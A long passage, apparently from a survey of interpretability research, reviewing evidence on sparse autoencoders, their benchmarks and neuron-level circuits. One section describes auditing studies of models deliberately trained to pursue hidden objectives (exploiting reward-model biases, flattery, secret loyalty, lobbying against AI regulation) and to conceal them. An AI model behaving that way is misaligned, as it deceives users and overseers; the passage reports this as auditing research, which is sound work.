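By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were missing from the smaller one, which had 768. One of them responded to "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.7 on other text to 3.3 when this latent was active, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller SAE therefore seems to have left something out rather than described it more coarsely.

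The problem with the larger SAEs was that some of their latents each resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, much as a "red cube" latent could replace separate ones for "red" and "cube". To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents including ones for scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

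Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so researchers should try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain much more than its listed parts. Even a direction that we can write as a mixture may be a unit for the model. In the earlier thought experiment about animals, the elephant direction was a mixture of fifty attributes, but one circuit read it directly.

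### What reconstruction leaves out

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild its "dark matter". If this were only a matter of missing latents, larger dictionaries should steadily remove it. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, however, each doubling of the dictionary helped less than the one before, or at best about as much:

| Latents | Squared error | Change from previous size |
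|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | −10% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | −6% |

With 128 times as many latents, the SAE still had 42% of the original error. This is consistent with the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4.

Removing the reconstruction error severely disrupted the model in Marks and colleagues' experiments, so the error isn't just harmless noise. Some of it probably consists of rare features, because the specialised SAEs in *Decoding Dark Matter* recovered part of it. The rest may not be a sparse sum of directions, in which case adding latents is the wrong way to reduce it.

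### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

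The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. The threshold for counting latents as shared was not especially strict, since it allowed an angle of about 46 degrees between their directions, and unrelated directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional residual stream are nearly perpendicular.

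Many of the unmatched latents had poor labels, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that a latent for these abbreviations could exist.

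These results look much worse than the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found between latents from two separately trained transformers, but that correlation measures whether latents are active on the same text, not whether they have the same direction. Bricken and colleagues also used an L1 penalty and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1 penalties than with TopK, and less overlap as dictionaries grew. They note that earlier comparisons of smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 found over 90% of latents in common. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. The evidence that SAEs learn consistent latents therefore comes mostly from small dictionaries, but researchers use large dictionaries to study large models.

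In a larger experiment, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all the other SAEs or in almost none.

Removing stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable latents often responded to spelling, and 39% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

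The unstable latents changed between runs, but together they covered similar parts of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs reliably find a shared region but divide it differently each time, which would mean that only the division into latents is arbitrary. However, the region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768, so two sets of directions could overlap a lot without having much specific structure in common.

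### Dividing up a circle

Two SAEs can represent the same curved feature with entirely different latents. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle, and one SAE represents them with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point on the circle is a sum of at most two of these directions with positive strengths. A second SAE could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees equally well. The closest latents in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none of them as shared.

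The circle is in the model's representations, but the SAE sets the boundaries between latents. The same problem arises for the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, because no character count is an obvious place to separate one latent from the next. Using more latents makes each one more specific without revealing a natural boundary. By contrast, if the days of the week really are seven separate clusters, there is much less choice about where to put the boundaries in an SAE with one latent per day.

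Paulo and Belrose mention curved features as a possible reason for their results, but nobody has shown how much of the disagreement between seeds these features cause. Independent features that always occur in the same small subspace could cause a similar problem without a curve, because an SAE could represent them in more than one way.

### Scrambled models

If latents only reflected patterns in text, an SAE should find similar latents in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team could make little sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone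 does.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the paper on randomly initialised transformers mentioned earlier, reports what looks like the opposite result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with copies in which they had replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and variance. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and they tested the labels by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had similar scores. Scores were close to chance for a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

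A random transformer can score well because it preserves sparse structure that is already in its input. If a token's vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the short list of active features, $z$, is the same. An SAE may therefore recover $z$, and a label such as "the token 'span'" can be completely correct.

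This explains much of the disagreement, because Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that represented more than a single token, while fuzzing scores a single-token latent as highly as an abstract one. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent, they found that latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in the later layers of trained models but remained tied to a few in random models. Model size also mattered. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had noticeably lower label scores, which fits the result from the one-layer transformer.

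### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder directions stayed fixed at random values throughout training. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Their headline comparison was:

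| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the random baselines look stronger than they are. With a completely fixed decoder, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. A soft-frozen direction of length 1 can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction. That is a large component in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so training can change a great deal. Even so, if the tests are meant to show that an SAE found the model's features, a dictionary with mostly arbitrary directions should not do this well.

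This control also tests something different from the scrambled models. A scrambled model has learned nothing, so any interpretable latents must come from the text or the architecture. Here the activations came from a trained Gemma model and reflected what it had learned. With more than 70,000 latents, some could match a concept even if their directions were not trained to do so. Korznikov and colleagues therefore describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

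They also observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their random starting points during ordinary training. This could help explain why different seeds give different latents, and why Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so some similarities between latents in different layers may come from their shared starting directions.

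### Tests with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs only 7–9%. Nearly all of these were the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. So an SAE could recover the right features, but reconstruction accuracy didn't show which SAE had done so. The percentages may not carry over to language models, whose activations have far more dimensions and therefore more room between directions.

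Real models rarely come with an answer key, but GPT-2's name-completion circuit provides a partial one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by the name to predict, the repeated name and the order of the two. For each value, such as "Mary" as the correct answer, they took the average activation over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change the answer from John to Mary, they could then compute

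$$a' = a - u_{\text{John}} + u_{\text{Mary}}.$$

They checked whether this edit gave the same prediction as an activation from a real prompt with Mary in John's place. Then they tried to make the same edits by changing only two SAE latents.

Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the directions based on known answers, but gated and especially TopK SAEs came close. This is some of the best evidence that SAEs can separate variables a model uses. However, the successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from this task, and the TopK version used exactly three latents per activation, one for each property in the description. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse than the trained ones. The limit of two latents may have made this test better at detecting poor directions than Korznikov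 and colleagues' editing test, which used a learned mask to choose the latents to transfer.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested SAEs on a language model designed so that its true features are known. The five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but allows only eight to be active at a time. The layer's output is therefore a sum of a few fixed directions with positive strengths, which is exactly what an SAE assumes. Most neurons also had clear meanings. A language model used their labels to predict their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

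An SAE with 8,192 latents, eight of them active, reconstructed the middle layer's output with an error of about 4%. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest decoder direction was 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 and made a smaller error. The transcoder kept its advantage when the team changed the sparsity, so the advantage did not depend on matching the layer's design exactly.

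This is particularly strong evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the right features, because the SAE's assumptions were true and its settings were correct. It also supports using transcoders for circuits, although 0.709 is still far from a perfect match. But the model is tiny, and its designers forced it to use sparse neurons, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary language models have a comparable set of true units to recover.

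*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests SAEs against criteria for a good set of "atomic interpretable units", so it doesn't need a known set of correct features for comparison. Each latent should represent one concept, no two latents should duplicate each other, and together they should cover all the relevant concepts. Every latent should be active on some inputs, but only a few should be active on each input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that contributed most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. Averaging over all latents therefore overstates the quality of the ones researchers will encounter most often. These criteria concern whether an explanation is usable, and an SAE could meet all of them without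 matching the model's own units.

### Do the latents need to be unique?

Better training can fix some of these faults. Gerasimov and colleagues collected directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the ones that appeared most often. After a little more training, the new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs, and fewer of their latents depended on the seed. But several SAEs could still learn the same misleading latent, because absorption lowers the training loss in every run.

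Bricken and colleagues' causal tests are good evidence against the suggestion that latents only describe the data, because SAE training doesn't use a latent's effect on the output. The scrambled transformer can't provide this kind of evidence. But the soft-frozen SAEs also passed a causal test, which limits the argument. A direction can affect the right behaviour because it overlaps with whatever the model uses, even if it isn't one of the model's own units.

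One could also accept that latents aren't unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Two dictionaries could then divide the same space differently and both be accurate. A useful division is enough for many purposes, such as removing a classifier's reliance on gender.

It matters much more for Olah's hope of checking a complete list of features for signs of danger. If an SAE has no latent for deception, the model may still represent deception in the reconstruction error, through a combination of other latents, or along a direction that an SAE trained with another seed would have found. Finding a latent and testing its effects can show that a model represents something, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

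## Are sparse autoencoder features useful for practical tasks?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare latents with, so researchers also test latents indirectly. If latents capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with tasks such as detecting harmful requests or changing what the model writes about. Researchers can score performance on these tasks without referring to interpretability, and can compare latents with simpler methods on the same data.

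In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that SAEs could be valuable even if they did not find a "true" set of concepts. But the team thought that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that was not easy before.

### Detecting harmful intent

The DeepMind team tried to detect harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. To make the task harder, they included jailbreaks (text meant to bypass a model's safety training) and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training.

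The team expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few latents, perhaps ones for danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

Instead, linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction were also worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

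SAEs did help the team clean up its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probes too.

Smith and colleagues considered these results disheartening but not decisive. But other teams had reported similar failures, and the few successes seemed narrow, so DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic SAE research, which became part of a wider change of strategy. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

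### More than a hundred classification tasks

A single task could be a bad fit for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

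In their main test, they selected a method for each task as a user might, taking the one that did best on validation data, and then scored it on new examples. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best option for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score on new examples.

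Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions. They tested SAEs with as few as two training examples, with one class making up as little as 5% of the data, and with up to half the training labels flipped at random. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these cases.

They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to decide whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. The latent was not active on the French phrase, unlike Claude 3 Sonnet's multilingual Golden Gate Bridge latent.

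Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When the team added probes that combined information from the whole prompt, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team repeatedly saw an early advantage for SAEs disappear when they looked harder for a good simple method.

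### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods used 144 examples per concept, mostly written by language models.

To score steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give

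$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + 1 + 1} = 1.2,$$

and a 0 on any of them gives 0, so a fluent response about the wrong subject earns nothing.

These are the averages across the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
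| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs on both tasks. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

The results in the table are less one-sided than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Choosing a latent using the examples instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the original gap therefore came from picking the wrong latent, and Wu and colleagues blame poor labels for part of the result. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Linear probes were among the best detectors but were worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that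 detects a concept well can still be poor at making the model produce it.

Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, warned in August 2024 that researchers were converging on SAEs too early, without a record of practical successes to justify neglecting the alternatives. He points out, for instance, that Anthropic did not compare its Golden Gate Bridge steering with asking the model to talk about the bridge. Earlier SAE papers did compare SAE features with neurons and other directions, but mostly on how interpretable they were, so his criticism seems fair.

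Potts also doubts that SAEs are as unsupervised as their supporters suggest. Researchers adjust the training until the results match their expectations, which he regards as informal supervision. When no latent matches a concept, researchers need another expensive training run to find out whether the model lacks that concept. He estimates that retraining the original Gemma Scope would cost at least $210,000, and thinks that thousands or even millions of small supervised models could be cheaper than one large SAE.

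He is almost as critical of the later turn against SAEs. In his view, negative evaluations carried little weight until influential people within the SAE movement expressed doubts, and then opinion changed too abruptly. He argues that shared benchmarks would help, because an unfashionable idea that performs well on them is more likely to be taken seriously. He acknowledges that researchers may then keep refining methods that score well instead of trying something new.

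### Have newer results closed the gap?

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to *AxBench*, shows that steering results depend heavily on choosing the right latents. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on others, then steered with the 50 best matches.

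At several of the sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored around 0.6 on this model. Randomly chosen latents with their original Neuronpedia labels still did about as badly as before. The SAEs came from the 2024 Gemma Scope release, and the sparsest worked about as well as less sparse ones. So the improvement came from matching latents to concepts more accurately, not from better SAEs.

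Prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA also favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that had a well-matched latent, while LoRA was tested on *AxBench*'s list. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on *AxBench*'s, which suggests that the new ones were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept. That is good evidence that these latents cause what their labels describe. But the method needs labelled data, and not needing it is one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, more useful in research than in products.

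Newer SAE designs have not clearly improved probing. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. The later designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that these benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher specifies a concept in advance, and there are already many ways to act on a specified concept. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the relevant concept, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, which is unknown only in that the researcher didn't know it was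 the relevant one.

Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text. It has three steps, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) also describes:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, with one vector for each headline.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model compare headlines that activate each selected latent with headlines that don't, and describe the difference as a hypothesis.

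Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting or the same procedure without an SAE. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. A related project examined which features of chatbot responses predict human preferences, and found that people in one dataset tended to prefer toxic responses and to dislike ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. The 2026 paper extends the second step so that researchers can control for other variables when selecting latents.

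Peng and colleagues give a good reason why faulty latents matter less when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses. Suppose a latent leads researchers to hypothesize that surprise attracts clicks. They can then have a language model mark every headline that expresses surprise and test the hypothesis without using the SAE again. If the latent misses half of the surprising headlines, the language model can still mark them, whereas a detector that relied on the latent would get them wrong.

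The second step is essential because an SAE produces so many candidates. If none of 10,000 latents were related to clicks, about 500 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore proposes both generating and testing hypotheses on a large scale. But testing can't recover a concept that has no latent. These successes are also little evidence about a language model's own units, because the SAE only has to divide a collection of texts usefully.

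### Does discovery need SAEs?

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits many of the results. It explains the failures in probing and steering, and why researchers could use transcoders, which Peng and colleagues group with SAEs, to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. But simple methods can also make discoveries.

In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation did this surprisingly well. The team then noticed that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have learned this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text was also most active on punctuation. The SAE was still more convenient, because its latents already had labels and could reveal several separate problems at once.

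Audits are a harder test of discovery. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a game from earlier that year in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. Samuel Marks, who worked on the game and on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, lists it among the tasks where SAEs at first seemed to be the best technique. Semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, then proved to be a good alternative. Marks concludes that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

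Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours. With only ordinary conversation, it named the right one about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to more than 50%. SAEs gave only limited help, and another tool that reads activations did better.

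SAEs had one clear success. Some of the models subtly argued against AI regulation, and in one group of them the agent never discovered this through conversation. The SAE tool listed the latents most active on 50 general prompts, and several concerned AI governance and safety policy. The agent guessed the behaviour from these and confirmed it with targeted questions. More often, the agent struggled to tell which latents in a long list were relevant, because it didn't know what it was looking for.

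Marks thinks that the division into known and unknown leaves out the most valuable use of interpretability. Sometimes developers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it, as with the classifier that relied on gender to tell professors from nurses. Removing latents corrected that classifier, but a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also worked well later. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but expects the approach to matter more when deleting words would not be enough, such as when separating a model's tendency to say what it believes from its tendency to say what the user believes. One reader of Marks's argument doubted that developers will often be unable to collect suitable data.

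### What losing to a probe shows

A linear probe has an advantage over SAE latents even if the latents are real units of the model. The probe is trained to find whichever direction best separates the labelled examples, and that direction need not be a unit of the model. In Olah's example, a probe for dog heads worked on a layer that had no dog-head detector. A perfect SAE for that layer would have no dog-head latent either, so its best single latent would do worse than the probe.

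"Harmful intent" may be a similar case. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent it as a basic concept, and that the probe may instead combine many other concepts. The model could also have a concept that differs slightly from the dataset's definition. Someone trying to understand the model would want to know about that concept, even though it would score lower.

Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thinks the DeepMind experiment mainly tested whether classifiers become more reliable when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. Neel Nanda, who worked on the experiment, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse results from SAEs, but that such a large gap suggested they had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform a probe.

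The lower scores of probes trained on reconstructions are harder to explain away. Like ordinary probes, these could use any direction, so they didn't need harmful intent to have a latent of its own. Their lower scores show that the SAE left out information that a linear probe can read. This is evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, but not that the latents it contains are arbitrary.

Some steering comparisons are more informative than others. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a latent's failure to steer as well as a prompt is weak evidence against it. Losing to difference in means is stronger evidence, because both methods add a single direction at the same layer. But Jørgensen and Hansen steered much more effectively by choosing better latents, so at least part of the problem was finding the right latent.

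Even if SAEs had scored better, that wouldn't have shown that their directions match the model's own, because the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues tested did almost as well as fully trained SAEs at identifying concepts and editing facts. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested a more direct test, which is to use latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

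## Are neurons interpretable units after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study directly. In 2026, four research projects challenged that judgement. If they are right, researchers can avoid many of the problems with SAEs, because finding neurons doesn't require training a second network. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, don't depend on an SAE's size or random seed, and are certainly parts of the model. These advantages don't make neurons understandable, though, and as recently as January, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) described polysemantic neurons as widespread.

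### How a gated neuron works

The one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 had ReLU neurons, which take one weighted sum and are never negative. Neurons in current models such as Llama and Qwen take two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$, called the gate and the up-projection, and multiply them:

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\, u.$$

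The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g/(1 + e^{-g})$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is well above zero and close to 0 when $g$ is well below zero, so it works as a soft switch. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector $w$ by $h$ and adds the result to the stream.

Suppose the gate is 4, so that $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is about 3.9. An up-projection of 2 then gives an activation of about 7.9, and an up-projection of −2 gives about −7.9. If the gate is −4 and the up-projection is 2, the activation is only about −0.14. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and when the gate is open, the up-projection determines the sign.

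A positive activation adds $w$ and a negative one adds $-w$. The two signs, or poles, have opposite effects on the stream, and different kinds of text may produce each one. A researcher who reads only the passages with the highest activations will miss what such a neuron does when its activation is negative.

### Smaller circuits from the same neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE units to explain how a model handles subject-verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this kind of gap to what earlier researchers counted as neurons. Those researchers usually used the entries of the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. These entries lie along the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. Using the activations $h$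 instead made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

They closed the rest of the gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, called RelP:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. Treat the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the $1/(1+e^{-g})$ part of each gate as constants. Apart from products such as gate times up-projection, every step is now linear.
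3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two numbers. If an activation is 3 × 2, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6, so the two factors would get credit for 12 in total. Halving gives each factor 3, which adds up to the true value.
4. Work backwards from the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference in its activation between the singular and plural prompts.

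This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the older method in the team's tests. The linear model only ranks the neurons. To test a circuit, they kept the highest-ranked neurons in the original model and set all the others to their average activations.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on four types of sentence, with 300 pairs used to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Removing those neurons also destroyed the behaviour almost completely, so the circuit wasn't missing a large set of backups. SAEs trained on MLP outputs did no better, even though their circuits could include reconstruction errors as units.

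Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's experiment on cities, states and capitals in the chat version of the model. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. This is strong evidence that earlier comparisons had underestimated neurons. But it mainly concerns how many units a circuit needs, and a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons could still be hard to understand.

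### The cat, the car and InceptionV1

The claim that most neurons are understandable comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

In 2020, Cammarata and Olah concluded that the cat faces and car fronts that activated one InceptionV1 neuron were unrelated. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. He also rejects the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there, something in a later layer should recover it, but he says nothing reads that combination of neurons.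 He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even worse, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car that larger networks divided among several. Superposition would instead lead us to expect smaller networks to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

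The experiment with different sizes is his best argument, because superposition and ordinary generalisation predict different results. But it is weaker evidence about language models, because superposition appeared in the toy models only when features were rare. An image classifier with a limited set of categories may have few features that are rare enough, while text mentions a huge number of people, places and phrases that each appear very rarely.

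### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%. He found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it began to detect "diy" too, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a small extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

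Under superposition, two meanings can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one doesn't help researchers find the other. If the neuron instead acquired new meanings related to its earlier ones, researchers can look for the connection.

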